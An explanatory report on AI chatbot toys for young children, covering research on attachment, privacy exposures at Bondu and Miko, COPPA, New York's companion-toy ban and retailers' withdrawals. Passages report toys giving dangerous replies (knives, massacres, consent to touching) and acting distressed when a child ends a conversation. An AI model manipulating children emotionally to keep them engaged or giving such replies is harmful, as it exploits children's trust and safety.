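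Children aged 6 to 12 are more likely than younger children to know that the voice comes from a computer program, but this protects them only partly. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which children attributed emotions and intentions to voice assistants such as Alexa, and some described the assistant as part of the family. A ten-year-old can know that a toy is a machine and still feel guilty about leaving it. Common Sense Media recommends no AI toys for children aged five and under, but only caution for ages 6 to 12.

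Another argument is that an agreeable toy doesn't teach children to compromise. Suppose a girl wants to be the dragon in every game. Her friend Maya will eventually refuse, and the two girls will argue and then work out a way to take turns, whereas a chatbot toy will let her be the dragon for six months. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, made a similar point to Education Week about relationships in which nobody says no, makes mistakes or repairs the damage afterward. A child used to a toy like this may find other children disappointing.

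The toys could also displace time with people and play that uses all the senses, said Rachel Franz of Fairplay, quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). The most serious version of this concern involves a child's bond with her caregivers. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a Senate committee that this bond affects many parts of her development, and that bots interfering with it would have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences", according to Murray and colleagues. This prediction is based on theories about caregivers, and nobody has observed a toy weakening such a bond.

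The early steps of the argument are convincing, but the harm depends heavily on what the toy replaces. In Common Sense Media's poll, 23% of parents said they were likely to use an AI toy instead of screen time. Half an hour with an AI toy may be no worse for a child than half an hour of cartoons, and may be better, but it is probably worse than half an hour with a sibling. A child with siblings and a busy preschool also gets plenty of practice at being told no, so the toy's constant agreement may affect her little. The risk is greater for an isolated child, who has fewer chances to practice and more reason to prefer the toy.

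### What researchers have seen children do

Very little research has tested these ideas. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases for studies of generative AI toys designed for children of five and under. Only seven of the 346 results qualified, and they contained "little to no evidence" about effects on education, development or mental health. Spichak, in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, dates the seven studies to 2019–2022, before toys with large language models became common.

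In a newer study, University of Cambridge researchers filmed 14 children playing for the first time with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, at children's centers in London. The children were three to five years old, according to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*. The researchers then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk.

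The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes children hugging and kissing Gabbo, a talking toy, and telling it that they loved it. One child suggested playing hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, a developmental psychologist who co-wrote the study, stressed that this behavior might only reflect vivid imaginations. Children also kiss teddy bears that don't talk, and the study had no group playing with a silent Gabbo, so it can't show how much of the affection was due to the talking. The children had only just met the toy, so the study also can't show whether their affection would have lasted.

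Gabbo often responded badly when children expressed their feelings. A three-year-old said, "I'm sad," and the toy misheard, called itself a happy little bot and changed the subject. When a five-year-old said, "I love you," it answered with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". That reply looks like a guardrail against emotional talk, though the researchers don't say where it came from. If so, it shows how hard the problem is for toy makers, because a warm answer encourages attachment, but a legal-sounding one could confuse or hurt a child who meant what she said. A better reply might thank her, say that toys can't love people and suggest telling someone at home.

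The toy also struggled with pretend play. It said it couldn't open an imaginary present. When told it was bedtime, it said it didn't sleep, Spichak reports. It mistook parents' voices for the child's, which made it hard for a family to play together. Several children became visibly frustrated.

These results don't fit well with the idea of a perfectly agreeable companion, since Gabbo frustrated children and some might have lost interest within a week. But children wouldn't learn from its failures what they learn from an argument with Maya, because the toy never detected that anything had gone wrong. Better speech recognition would remove much of the frustration and make the toy more like the agreeable companion critics fear.

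Goodacre's main concern is that a child might tell the toy about her feelings instead of an adult, and then get no comfort from either. The study observed children mentioning feelings to Gabbo and getting poor answers, but it didn't observe them confiding less in their parents.

Older children were more suspicious of the toys. In October 2025, Dangol and colleagues gave Gabbo and two other Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 at the University of Washington. Each of the two sessions included about 45 minutes for playing with the toys and working on their own design ideas. The children treated the toys as social beings and tried to work out whether each was more like a peer, an authority or a companion. When the toys misunderstood them or behaved oddly, the children tested and provoked them, and their play became more adversarial.

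The Washington and Cambridge children differed in more than age, so comparing them doesn't establish that children grow out of being fooled at about six. The Washington children belonged to a group that regularly helps adults design technology, so they were used to criticizing it, and they had other children to show off to. The Cambridge children met a cuddly toy with a parent nearby. A fair comparison would give four-year-olds and nine-year-olds the same toy in the same room and ask them the same questions about whether it could feel sad.

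*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent studies, had 76 children aged 7 to 9 bring in their own toys and design chatbots to speak as them, rather than use a commercial chatbot toy. The study took place during a two-week workshop in five elementary schools. The voice came from a computer that showed a photograph of the toy. The children mostly asked about the character's identity and knowledge, but also tested its memory and relationships. When the character didn't match their design, they usually corrected it, persisted or tested it again.

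This is encouraging, but the workshop was partly meant to teach children to question AI, and teachers could make the chatbot give wrong facts for that purpose. A child playing alone with a chatbot toy doesn't get that lesson. Most of the children also chose to design kind, supportive characters, which suggests that companies didn't create the wish for a friendly toy, though they may be exploiting it.

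### Possible benefits

The evidence for benefits is about as thin as the evidence for harm. Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge project thought AI toys could help children develop communication skills. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, which draws on a survey, focus groups and a workshop, reports that people who work with young children saw a possible role for the toys in language but thought friendship was inappropriate. They also worried that any benefits would reach only families who could afford the toys. These are informed opinions, and neither project measured children's vocabulary before and after they used a toy.

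There is better evidence for a narrower benefit. Dana Suskind, a pediatric cochlear implant surgeon at the University of Chicago, told Spichak that in studies, children who were anxious about reading found it easier to read with a social robot. This is probably because a robot doesn't sigh or laugh at a mistake. The endless patience that critics consider bad preparation for friendship may therefore help children practice a skill. Suskind added that these children still have to learn to read in front of people.

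Common Sense Media accepts that the toys can encourage curiosity and tell personalized stories, but found no evidence that they teach better than ordinary toys or parents do. The toys can also teach children things that are wrong, as when Bondu confidently gave the wrong answer to a question about the most abundant elements in the Milky Way. Such errors matter more if children trust the toys, and the research on that is mixed. Dangol and colleagues cite work suggesting that children can trust AI too much, while Xiao and colleagues describe a study of longer-term use in which children adjusted their follow-up questions according to how accurate the answers seemed.

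Disabled children might gain more than most. A child with a speech delay could repeat a word to a toy 50 times without embarrassment. But Common Sense Media warns that speech recognition performs differently with accents and voices that are still developing, so it may not work well for the children who most need the practice. None of the three recent studies tested this.

### What a long-term study would have to measure

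R.J. Cross of PIRG warned that the full effects will be unknown until the first children raised with AI companions grow up, Daily Voice reported. That is true of effects on adults, but many of the harms critics describe should appear within a year or two if they are real. A study that looked for them would have to measure:

- **Time.** Parents could keep diaries of what the child does each day, to show whether the toy replaces television, solitary play or time with people.
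- **Behavior with other children.** Observers who don't know which toy a child owns could record how she shares, argues and reacts to a refusal.
- **Comfort.** Researchers could record whom the child goes to when she is upset, and whether that changes.
- **Beliefs.** They could ask her every few months whether the toy can be sad or lonely.
- **Language.** Recordings could show how her speech develops and how much her parents talk with her.

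The study would also need the toy's own conversation records, since a software update could change its personality halfway through.

The comparison groups matter as much as the measurements. Common Sense Media tells parents to watch for distress when a child is separated from an AI toy, but many three-year-olds also get upset when separated from an ordinary stuffed animal. One group should therefore have a silent plush toy. A second could have the same toy with a chatbot that answers questions but has no memory and doesn't present itself as a friend, and a third could have the full companion. Comparing the last two would test the distinction that New York's law makes between companion toys and other talking toys.

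Such a study would have to be far larger than any so far. Detecting a small effect, one that would move an average child from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile in social skills, takes roughly 400 children in each group. A study with three groups would need 1,200 children, plus extra families to replace those who drop out.

Parents may reasonably object to having their child randomly assigned a toy that might harm her. Researchers could instead recruit families who already plan to buy a companion toy and ask a randomly chosen half to wait a year. That would be easier to justify, but the comparison would end when the waiting families got their toys, so it couldn't show whether a difference at age four still mattered at seven.

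## What the toys record and where the data goes

A chatbot toy usually sends a child's words to several companies before it can answer, and some makers keep a written record of the conversation for months. In early 2026, outsiders found that two makers, Bondu and Miko, had left records of children's conversations open to the public. Federal and New York privacy laws already restrict what toy companies can do with this data. New York's toy ban will stop some new collection, but it doesn't require anyone to delete data they already have.

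### When the toys listen

The most private design is a button that the child must hold down while speaking. Kumma, a toy bear, has one in its paw, so it records only when the child wants it to. Murray and colleagues consider this the safest way for a toy to listen.

Miko 3 waits for a wake phrase, "Hey Miko" or "Hello Miko". It has to process sound all the time to catch the phrase, and the family has to trust that it discards everything else. After the phrase, it records until 10 seconds after the child stops speaking. Forty questions in an afternoon could add nearly seven minutes of other sound in the room to the recordings, such as a parent's phone call.

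Curio's Grok needs no button or wake word and records everything near it whenever it is on. PIRG's researchers discovered this in 2025 when the rocket-shaped toy joined in their conversations, once commenting on another toy. PIRG's 2026 tests found that Grok still listened all the time and that Ropet's robotic pet did too. Constant listening lets a three-year-old who can't remember a wake word use the toy, but it also means the toy records babysitters, visiting friends and arguing parents.

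The Ropet toy has a camera too. Daily Voice reports that it unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in "Minor Mode", a setting that Ropet claims prevents new photos. This is worse than a microphone that a company admits is always on, because a parent who switched on the setting would wrongly believe the toy wasn't taking photos.

### Which companies receive the data

If a five-year-old tells Curio's rocket, "My brother Sam broke his arm at Grandma's," Murray and colleagues think the recording probably leaves the toy before Curio deletes it, because Curio uses an outside company's speech recognition. The text then goes to the language model's supplier. Curio stores a transcript for 90 days, and parents can read it. By then, three companies have probably handled the sentence, which includes information about a second child.

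In 2025, Curio's privacy policy listed four outside services that might collect or hold a child's data: OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services and Kids Web Services, which checks parental consent. A guide for parents on Curio's website names only the last two. In it, Curio promises that the "third-party AI service" keeps data no longer than a single conversation, but doesn't name the service. Curio may have changed suppliers, or it may now get its language model through Microsoft. Parents can't tell which from the guide, even though Curio uses it to criticize other companies for referring vaguely to "our partners".

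Other makers disclose less:

| Toy | What starts a recording | What the maker may keep | Who else may receive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | Switching the toy on | Transcripts for 90 days; no recordings after transcription | Four named companies |
| Miko 3 | A wake word | Transcripts, to improve speech recognition; biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years | Game developers, business partners, advertising partners and others, all unnamed |
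| Kumma | Holding down a button | Unknown, because PIRG could find no policy for the toy | At least the supplier of the language model |

These were the makers' stated practices in late 2025, and outsiders can't easily check them. Kumma has the most private way of listening, but the least information is available about what happens to the data afterward. Its setup also used an unsecured wireless connection, and the researchers' computer displayed a warning that other people might be able to see what they sent.

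A toy that stores facts about a child may send them to an outside company many times. The security researcher Thacker (2026) found in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that Bondu's system gave the language model a child's profile and earlier conversations as background for new replies. Bondu was using OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. A child's remark about their arm could therefore go to one of those companies again weeks later, when the child was asking about dinosaurs.

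In June, Amir (2026) reported in *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* that the phone apps that come with AI toys were also collecting personal data and might have more access to a phone than they should.

### Conflicting statements about Miko

Miko's public statements are hard to reconcile with its privacy policy. The policy that Murray and colleagues read in 2025 allowed the company to keep biometric data for up to three years and to collect information about a child's "emotional states". But in a February press release, Miko (2026) said it "does not store or disperse any personal, voice or visual data". Miko also says on its website that it stores no facial recognition data and uses the camera only for features that run on the robot itself.

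Some of this may be legal caution, since lawyers often write a policy that permits more than the company does. The three-year period may also have changed, because Miko's *Privacy Policy* (2026) was updated on March 30. But the press release contradicts itself, because it also advertises that the robot learns a child's name and that parents can view usage reports. Both features require Miko to store something about the child, on the robot if not on its servers.

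Parents probably want stricter limits than any of these policies provide. In the poll cited by Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), 27% of parents were comfortable with a toy saving data if they could view and delete it, and 19% only if the data stayed on the device. Most of the toys store data in the cloud, and Common Sense Media warns that deletion is often incomplete or impossible. For example, deleting the transcript of a conversation doesn't remove its effect on an AI model already trained on it.

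### How Bondu exposed children's conversations

Bondu sells a talking stuffed toy for children aged three to nine. In January 2026, a neighbor who had ordered two asked Thacker whether they were safe, and Thacker asked a friend, Joel Margolis, to help him check. After about half an hour, Margolis noticed an unfamiliar Bondu web address in the technical information that the company's site sends to browsers. The address led to a page with a "Login with Google" button, and when he logged in with his own account, he reached the control panel that Bondu used to run its toys.

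The panel checked that visitors had a Google account, but not that they worked for Bondu. The researchers also found that the system supplying data to Bondu's app didn't check whether people were allowed to see the profiles they requested, so anyone who guessed a child's ID number could retrieve that child's profile.

The panel contained more than 50,000 transcripts, according to US Senator Hassan's letter to the company (2026). It also showed children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, the names of their relatives, and the goals their parents had set for them. It gave each toy's rough location, based on its internet address. Anyone logged in could restart the toys or update their software. The researchers found no way to listen through a toy's microphone or change what it said during a conversation.

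A stranger could use these details to win a child's trust. Someone who knows her brother's name, her favorite food and what she calls her toy could pass for a family friend. Hassan also raised the risk of identity theft, which a child may not discover until she applies for credit as an adult.

Bondu responded quickly once the report reached the right person. Margolis emailed the support team at 4:43 p.m. on Saturday, January 10, and contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later. He sent the full report at 6:44, and Bondu had taken the panel offline by 6:54. The company fixed the other flaw by the next day, and its own review found a few more access problems. Thacker praised Bondu's reaction and its existing practice of automatically deleting voice recordings after a set time.

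Bondu said it had found no evidence of misuse by anyone other than the researchers, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. That finding is only as reliable as the company's own records. Thacker writes that Bondu checked the access logs for the panel, but someone who guessed ID numbers wouldn't have needed the panel, and it is unclear whether Bondu's records would have shown that kind of access.

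Too many people had access to the transcripts even before the researchers did. Bondu promised on its website that access was "strictly limited to authorized core team members", but Thacker found that the whole team shared customer support work and could see the data. Hassan asked how many employees had access, how long the company kept transcripts and whether it had warned its customers.

### How Miko exposed its robots' replies

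A month later, staff for Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal found a similar problem at Miko. They recorded the internet traffic between a Miko 3 and the company's servers and discovered that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the robots' spoken replies. In its February 11 letter to Miko, Senator Blackburn's office estimated that thousands, and possibly tens of thousands, of conversations going back to December 2025 were exposed.

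The files contained only the robot's half of each conversation, but a reply like "I'm sorry your dad moved out, Ella" reveals most of what the child said. The replies often included names and personal details, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal. Miko took the files down after receiving the senators' letter.

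Miko's press release came out five days after the letter and doesn't mention the exposure. It does announce that new robots will arrive with open-ended AI conversation switched off. This is a useful change because Miko will have much less to collect from families who leave it off.

The press release also cites annual security audits and a certificate from kidSAFE, a private program that certifies children's products. Neither prevented the exposure, so a certificate isn't proof that a company's servers are secure. The senators asked what testing kidSAFE had done on Miko's devices before certifying them.

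Connected toys had security failures long before generative AI. In 2015, a hacker took data on more than six million children from the toy maker VTech, and in 2017 researchers found that the company behind CloudPets, a line of stuffed animals, had left about two million voice messages in an unprotected database. Mattel withdrew Hello Barbie after public objections over hacking and privacy. The mistakes at Bondu and Miko were just as basic. But a chatbot toy can collect far more personal material, because it keeps asking questions and a child may answer as she would a friend.

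Deleting the audio but keeping the transcripts solves only part of the privacy problem. It addresses the best-known fear about voice data, which is that criminals will clone a child's voice and use it to convince parents that their child is in danger. Cloning a voice may take only three seconds of audio. But neither exposure seems to have included recordings of children, and the danger in both cases came from what the conversations revealed.

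### What privacy law already requires

COPPA applies to companies that run online services for children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, counts internet-connected toys among those services. Before collecting personal information, including a recording of a child's voice, a company must tell a parent what it collects and get "verifiable" consent, for example through a card payment or an identity check. A toy maker can do this in the phone app before the chatbot starts working.

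FoloToy didn't ask for consent before PIRG's researchers started talking to Kumma, either straight out of the box or after they had set the bear up online. This looks like a violation of COPPA. The COPPA rules have an exception for a recording that a company uses only to answer a child's request and then deletes immediately, but it is probably too narrow to cover a chatbot that invites a child to talk about herself and sends her words to another company.

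A parent's consent doesn't give the company unlimited use of the data. COPPA also requires a toy maker to:

- collect no more than the activity reasonably needs, so a story about dragons shouldn't require a scan of the child's face;
- keep data only as long as necessary, under a written policy;
- let parents see their child's data and have it deleted;
- get separate consent before giving data to other companies for purposes the toy doesn't need; and
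- protect the data with reasonable security.

The FTC tightened these rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. The new rules forbid keeping children's data indefinitely. Miko's three-year retention period isn't indefinite, but the company would still have to explain why it needs a child's face scan for that long after she last used the robot. The FTC also considers training AI models a purpose that requires separate consent. Curio says it doesn't need that consent because it doesn't train AI on children's data.

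The FTC would probably have had a strong case against Bondu under the security requirement, since a control panel that admits any Google user is hard to call reasonable security. The consent requirement is harder to apply to an always-on toy. Ella's father can consent to the toy recording Ella, but not to it recording a friend who comes to play, and the toy can't easily tell the children apart. Hassan asked Bondu how it protected children who used a toy that belonged to another family.

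New York's own Child Data Protection Act, which took effect in June 2025, covers connected devices as well as websites and apps. It protects everyone under 18, but for children 12 or younger it mostly allows whatever COPPA allows, so it changes little about what a toy for five-year-olds may record. It does prohibit selling children's data, and lets New York's attorney general seek up to $5,000 per violation without relying on the FTC.

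Neither law guarantees that families will hear about an exposure. New York's separate data breach law requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of information are exposed, such as Social Security numbers, bank details and biometric data. It might not require notice for a transcript of a four-year-old talking about her grandmother.

In September 2025, the FTC accused Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable robots, of violating COPPA by letting its app collect thousands of children's precise locations without parental consent. Apitor had built another company's software into the app, and that software gathered the data. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, but the FTC suspended it because the company couldn't pay. The case shows that a toy maker is responsible for outside software in its products, but also that a small foreign company may lose little by breaking the rules.

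The National reported that PIRG concluded in 2025 that regulators should enforce the privacy laws that already apply to AI products. Consistent enforcement would address much of what PIRG found, especially the lack of consent in Kumma's case. It would do less about an always-on microphone, which can be legal if parents consent.

### What a sales ban adds

The ban's main advantage over privacy law is that it blocks the sale of a toy before the company can collect any data. To enforce COPPA, a regulator has to find out what happens on a company's servers, and the public learned about the problems at Bondu and Miko from outsiders who investigated. To enforce the toy ban, the attorney general can show that a company sold a prohibited toy.

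The ban doesn't cover data that companies already hold. Bondu doesn't have to delete any transcripts when the ban begins in February 2027, and toys already in homes can keep recording. Parents who want their child's data deleted have to ask each company under COPPA. They may struggle to confirm that the company has also removed it from backups and its suppliers' systems, which is why Blackburn and Blumenthal asked Miko how it does this.

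The ban could slightly raise the risk for families who keep their toys. A small company that loses sales, in New York or in other states that copy the ban, would have less money for security while its servers still held children's conversations. The ban has no rule for what happens to that data if the company closes.

The ban covers only companion toys, so a talking globe with an always-on microphone could remain legal. The industry group Tech:NYC wanted New York to pass a general privacy law first. Such a law could cover the globe, companion toys and phone apps.

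Makers that remove a toy's memory to avoid the ban might also store less data, but they wouldn't have to. A company could keep every transcript of a child's conversations to improve its speech recognition, even if the toy couldn't use them and seemed to forget what the child had said.

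## How advocates, toy makers and retailers responded

Child-safety groups welcomed New York's ban, and the main trade group for US toy companies opposed it. The law won't apply until the holiday season is over, but retailers acted sooner. By December 4, 2026, Amazon had removed most children's chatbot toys from its US and Canadian sites, and eBay had announced a worldwide ban.

### Why supporters wanted a pause

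R.J. Cross of PIRG likes that New York's ban is temporary. She told Giella that a pause gives AI companies, toy makers, retailers and regulators time to work out "what role AI should play in our children's lives, if any". In a December statement that Tangermann quotes, she said there was still no consensus on that question and that "we should move with caution".

Her argument depends on the claim that families lose little by waiting, so it doesn't require proof that the toys harm children's development. That claim seems true for most families, since a four-year-old can play with a bear that doesn't talk in the meantime.

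Fairplay is less open to the toys than PIRG. Rachel Franz, who runs its program for young children, said there is "no place for AI toys in children's lives", according to Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*. Taken literally, her statement rules out the toys whatever tests show, whereas Cross can imagine a good educational toy. But a letter Fairplay helped organize in November asks retailers not to sell the toys until independent testing shows they are safe.

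Alliance 4 Children, a British nonprofit, also wants makers to prove that AI toys are safe first. Its co-chief executive, J. Paul Wright, told Giella that children shouldn't have the toys until someone independent has shown they are safe. Jo Frost, the parenting expert from the television show *Supernanny*, advises the group. She welcomed Hochul's decision and said children must never be "the testing ground" for such technology.

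This is a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that when a product might do serious harm and the evidence is incomplete, the seller should have to show it is safe. The principle is reasonable for toys, but how long it keeps them off the market depends on what counts as proof. A laboratory could test a toy's replies in weeks, but a company that started a long-term study of children's friendships today might not finish before New York's ban expires.

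Common Sense Media's position is less clear. Senator Steve Padilla used the group's January assessment to argue for California's ban. In his office's *New Study of AI Toys Highlights Need for Padilla’s Proposed Moratorium*, he said sales should stop until manufacturers had "worked out the dangers". But the group advises parents to avoid AI toys for children up to age five and to be cautious from 6 to 12, while New York's ban treats both age groups the same. City & State reported that when the group's founder, James Steyer, urged Hochul to sign a bill in June, he meant the broader one on children's chatbots. He may well support the toy ban too, but his statement doesn't show that.

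Some consumer advocates want other states to copy the ban because they don't trust companies to judge the safety of their own products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026). Alilo's bunny failed PIRG's tests again after the company had promised a review, which supports the advocates' view.

### What toy companies said

The Toy Association, a trade group, opposes moratoriums and supports studying the toys, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). Lawmakers dropped the official study from New York's bill and kept the ban.

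The association is also writing safety guidelines. The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026) described them to members in March as "rigorous" and voluntary, and the association was still developing them when Hochul signed the law eight months later. Guidelines could help a well-meaning company that doesn't know how to test a chatbot, but they would have much less effect on the obscure vendors that sell many of these toys online, which may not belong to the association and can ignore its advice.

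Miko told Giella that it shared New York's commitment to protecting children, supported clear standards and was working to comply with state laws. It didn't say how it would comply, but the obvious way would be to sell its robot in New York without the chatbot.

Miko also said its robot beat leading general-purpose AI models on the company's own child-safety tests. This is weak evidence, because Miko chose the tests and developers build those models mainly for adults. PIRG's assessment is better evidence. Miko says PIRG's 2026 report found Miko's guardrails the most consistent, and PIRG did find the Miko 3 less likely than before to protest when a conversation ended.

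Curio, FoloToy and Mattel don't seem to have commented publicly on the New York law. Mattel has little reason to, since it isn't selling a toy that the ban would cover. Tech:NYC commented when Gounardes announced his plan in March, but no technology group seems to have responded to the signing.

Sesame Workshop, the nonprofit behind *Sesame Street*, has decided not to make AI versions of its characters. Its chief executive, Sherrie Rollins Westin, told Fortune that an AI-powered Elmo could compete with "the important connection between adult and child", Giella reports. Her concern is about attachment, so better filters for bad language wouldn't resolve it. Many children love Elmo before they own an Elmo toy, so a talking one would start with an advantage over an unfamiliar plush rabbit.

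The decision covers "AI-powered anthropomorphic toys", meaning toys that resemble people or characters with human traits. Sesame Workshop could still use a language model in, for example, a reading program that didn't pretend to be Elmo.

### Testing the case against a ban

The most detailed case against banning chatbot toys is *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, testimony that Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, submitted to California lawmakers on March 25, 2026. California's bill then covered toys for anyone under 18, and lawmakers later lowered the limit to under 16. The testimony doesn't discuss New York's law, which covers children up to 12, so some of its arguments apply better to that law than others do.

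The foundation argues that companies have no reason to compete on safety if a toy with filters and parental controls is just as illegal as one with neither. The same argument applies to New York's ban. PIRG found in its November tests that Curio's Grok had strong guardrails and that Kumma had improved, while the GoLabs panda listed places to find knives. All three toys become illegal to sell on the same day if they count as companions.

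Supporters can reply that guardrails only control what a toy says. A toy that never says anything unsuitable might still become a lonely child's main friend, and may be more likely to do so than a rude one. For someone whose main worry is attachment, the well-behaved toy has the same fault as the rude one, so there is reason to ban both.

It is also unclear whether competition was making the toys safer. FoloToy fixed Kumma after PIRG published the bear's conversations and OpenAI cut off the company's access. The threat of losing sales seems to have worked, but FoloToy also knew it could win them back by improving the bear. The best argument against New York's ban seems to be that companies can't regain sales there by improving their toys, at least until 2032. They still have a reason to improve toys they sell in other states, though it weakens if more states pass bans.

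The foundation warned that California's bill could cover educational products such as AI tutors and learning platforms that use play. That concern was fair because the bill included 17-year-olds, but it is much weaker against New York's law, which applies only to toys that are made for young children and have a chatbot that imitates a relationship. Stores can still sell a talking globe that answers questions about volcanoes, for example.

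Some useful products could still disappear. A robot that helps a nervous reader might work better if it remembered which words upset her, asked how she was feeling and chatted about her day. Those features could make it an AI companion. But there is very little evidence that today's companion toys teach children much. Giella says one of the main findings of an earlier PIRG report was that the toys lacked the educational benefits companies advertise. Dana Suskind, the surgeon who described how robots can help anxious readers, signed the November letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys, so she evidently doesn't think this benefit justifies selling the current ones.

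The foundation says a ban only postpones the need for safety standards, because when it ends, lawmakers will still have to decide how to regulate the toys and will be "no closer to a framework than they are today". Gounardes says in a statement on the New York State Senate website that experts would use the pause to study the toys, but the signed law doesn't require a study.

The foundation's prediction is still too pessimistic. The Toy Association is writing guidelines, Amazon has set its own requirements, and researchers can keep testing the toys in other states. New York could adopt the best rules that result from this work.

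Some standards would be fairly easy to write. A laboratory could hold thousands of scripted conversations with a toy's chatbot, including long ones, and count the unsuitable replies. To be 95% confident that the chatbot fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such conversations, the laboratory would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure. Software could run most of them directly, saving testers months of talking to the toy. The maker would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, and the result would depend on the quality of the scripts.

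Maryland lawmakers considered requiring manufacturers to assess a toy's safety before selling it, according to *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* on Mondaq, but the bill died, Pluribus News reported. Such a rule would answer the objection that a ban also blocks careful makers, because they could qualify to sell their toys. It would still need a separate way to address children's attachment to the toys, which scripted questions can't measure.

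The foundation also expects foreign companies to keep building the toys "without regard for California law" while local firms fall behind. New York's ban applies to all toys sold in the state, wherever they come from, so a company in Shenzhen gains no advantage there over one in Brooklyn. It gains an advantage outside the state, because the Brooklyn company can't manufacture chatbot toys in New York even to sell them elsewhere. Few, if any, of the best-known toys seem to come from New York factories, so this probably has little practical effect.

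Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, said in March that New York should start with a comprehensive data privacy law, Route Fifty reported. She is probably right about data collection, but such a law wouldn't stop a toy from explaining how to light a match or acting sad when a child leaves.

Samuels mainly argued that a privacy law should come first. She said "more targeted proposals" on games and toys could build on that law, so she wasn't rejecting special rules for toys. Gounardes hadn't yet published the text of his bill, so she was responding only to the idea. Lawmakers could pass a privacy law and keep the ban, and waiting for the privacy law would have left the toys on sale.

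The Toy Association has similarly argued that existing rules already help. In its standing statement on connected toys, the association cites guidance from ASTM, which writes technical standards, and praises the FTC for allowing voice-activated toys whose makers promptly delete recordings. Prompt deletion is a good rule for a toy that obeys simple commands, but it protects privacy less if a chatbot's maker keeps the transcripts.

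### The letter to Amazon and eBay

On November 23, the day before Hochul signed the law, a coalition of more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. Its members included Fairplay, Alliance 4 Children, the early-childhood group Zero to Three and The Anxious Generation Movement, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt leads. According to Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*, the coalition asked the companies to:

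- suspend listings for toys with generative AI chatbots that sellers market to children under 16, or that such children are likely to use;
- keep them off sale until independent tests show that they are safe, including for children's psychology, development and privacy;
- stop listings that present chatbots to children as friends, and correct contradictory age labels; and
- warn earlier buyers about the risks and offer them refunds.

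These requests go well beyond New York's law. They cover any generative chatbot in a toy, not only companion chatbots, and include teenagers up to 15. They would also help families who already own one of these toys, which the law doesn't do.

The coalition had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, and nearly 30 on its UK site in late October. The contradictory age labels made the problem harder to fix, because a retailer searching its catalog by age would miss a toy for three-year-olds that was listed for ages 16 to 18. Several listings also advertised that the toy could clone family members' voices, which might let it talk to a child in her grandmother's voice.

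The coalition argued that a maker can change a toy's AI remotely, so a toy that behaves well today could behave differently tomorrow. That is a good reason to distrust a single test, but it also complicates the coalition's own request for independent testing, because retailers would have to require new tests after major updates.

Amazon first responded by removing the products the coalition had named while it reviewed the claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. Removing one listing at a time works badly, as an earlier case in the same article shows. Amazon had taken down a plush bunny that gave Alliance 4 Children's testers a dangerous answer about consent to touching, but the group said the bunny was back within 48 hours under a different seller, and Amazon had to remove it again.

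### What the retailers removed

Retailers had started removing individual toys before the letter. Amazon was slower than Walmart, Target and Macy's to drop the Contixo Pixie-Paw, the plush cat that described massacres. Amazon had sold the cat to NBC News but didn't answer NBC's questions, and was still offering it on November 17, Tangermann reported. By November 21, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG had flagged, according to Belsky.

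The evidence shows only that Walmart and Macy's removed particular products, but some later reports described a broader withdrawal. Wingfield (2026), in *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns*, wrote that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had stopped selling new AI-powered toys for children, and gave the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny as examples.

Amazon and eBay went further in December:

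| Retailer | What it removed or banned | What it may still sell |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Most children's AI chatbot toys, in the US and Canada | Toys from brands it approves in advance; toys in other countries |
| eBay | Children's toys that connect to a "companion AI chatbot", worldwide | Possibly toys with chatbots that aren't companions |
| Walmart | The Pixie-Paw and the toys PIRG flagged | AI toys that meet its certification requirements |
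| Macy's | The Pixie-Paw and the toys PIRG flagged | Other AI toys |
| Target | The Pixie-Paw | Other AI toys |

Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands: Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. Ebloma makes a $199 talking yeti that told testers where to find batteries and plastic bags, according to a photo caption in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). But Miko's and Curio's guardrails did well in PIRG's tests, so Amazon treated good and bad toys alike. Critics accuse the law of doing the same.

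Sellers of AI toys can return to Amazon. An Amazon representative told PIRG that brands selling these toys must get approval in advance and meet "additional safety and privacy requirements". *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares this with the screening Amazon might use for fire extinguishers and life jackets. Advance approval should make it harder for a removed toy to return under another seller's name.

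Amazon hasn't explained what a toy must do to meet its requirements, which could involve thousands of test conversations or little more than a form and a privacy certificate. Franz told Giella that a few toys had already "slipped through the cracks", and Fairplay wants Amazon to publish its process and consult child development experts.

Walmart says it blocks AI-powered and internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements. If that system was already running in November, it failed to block the Pixie-Paw.

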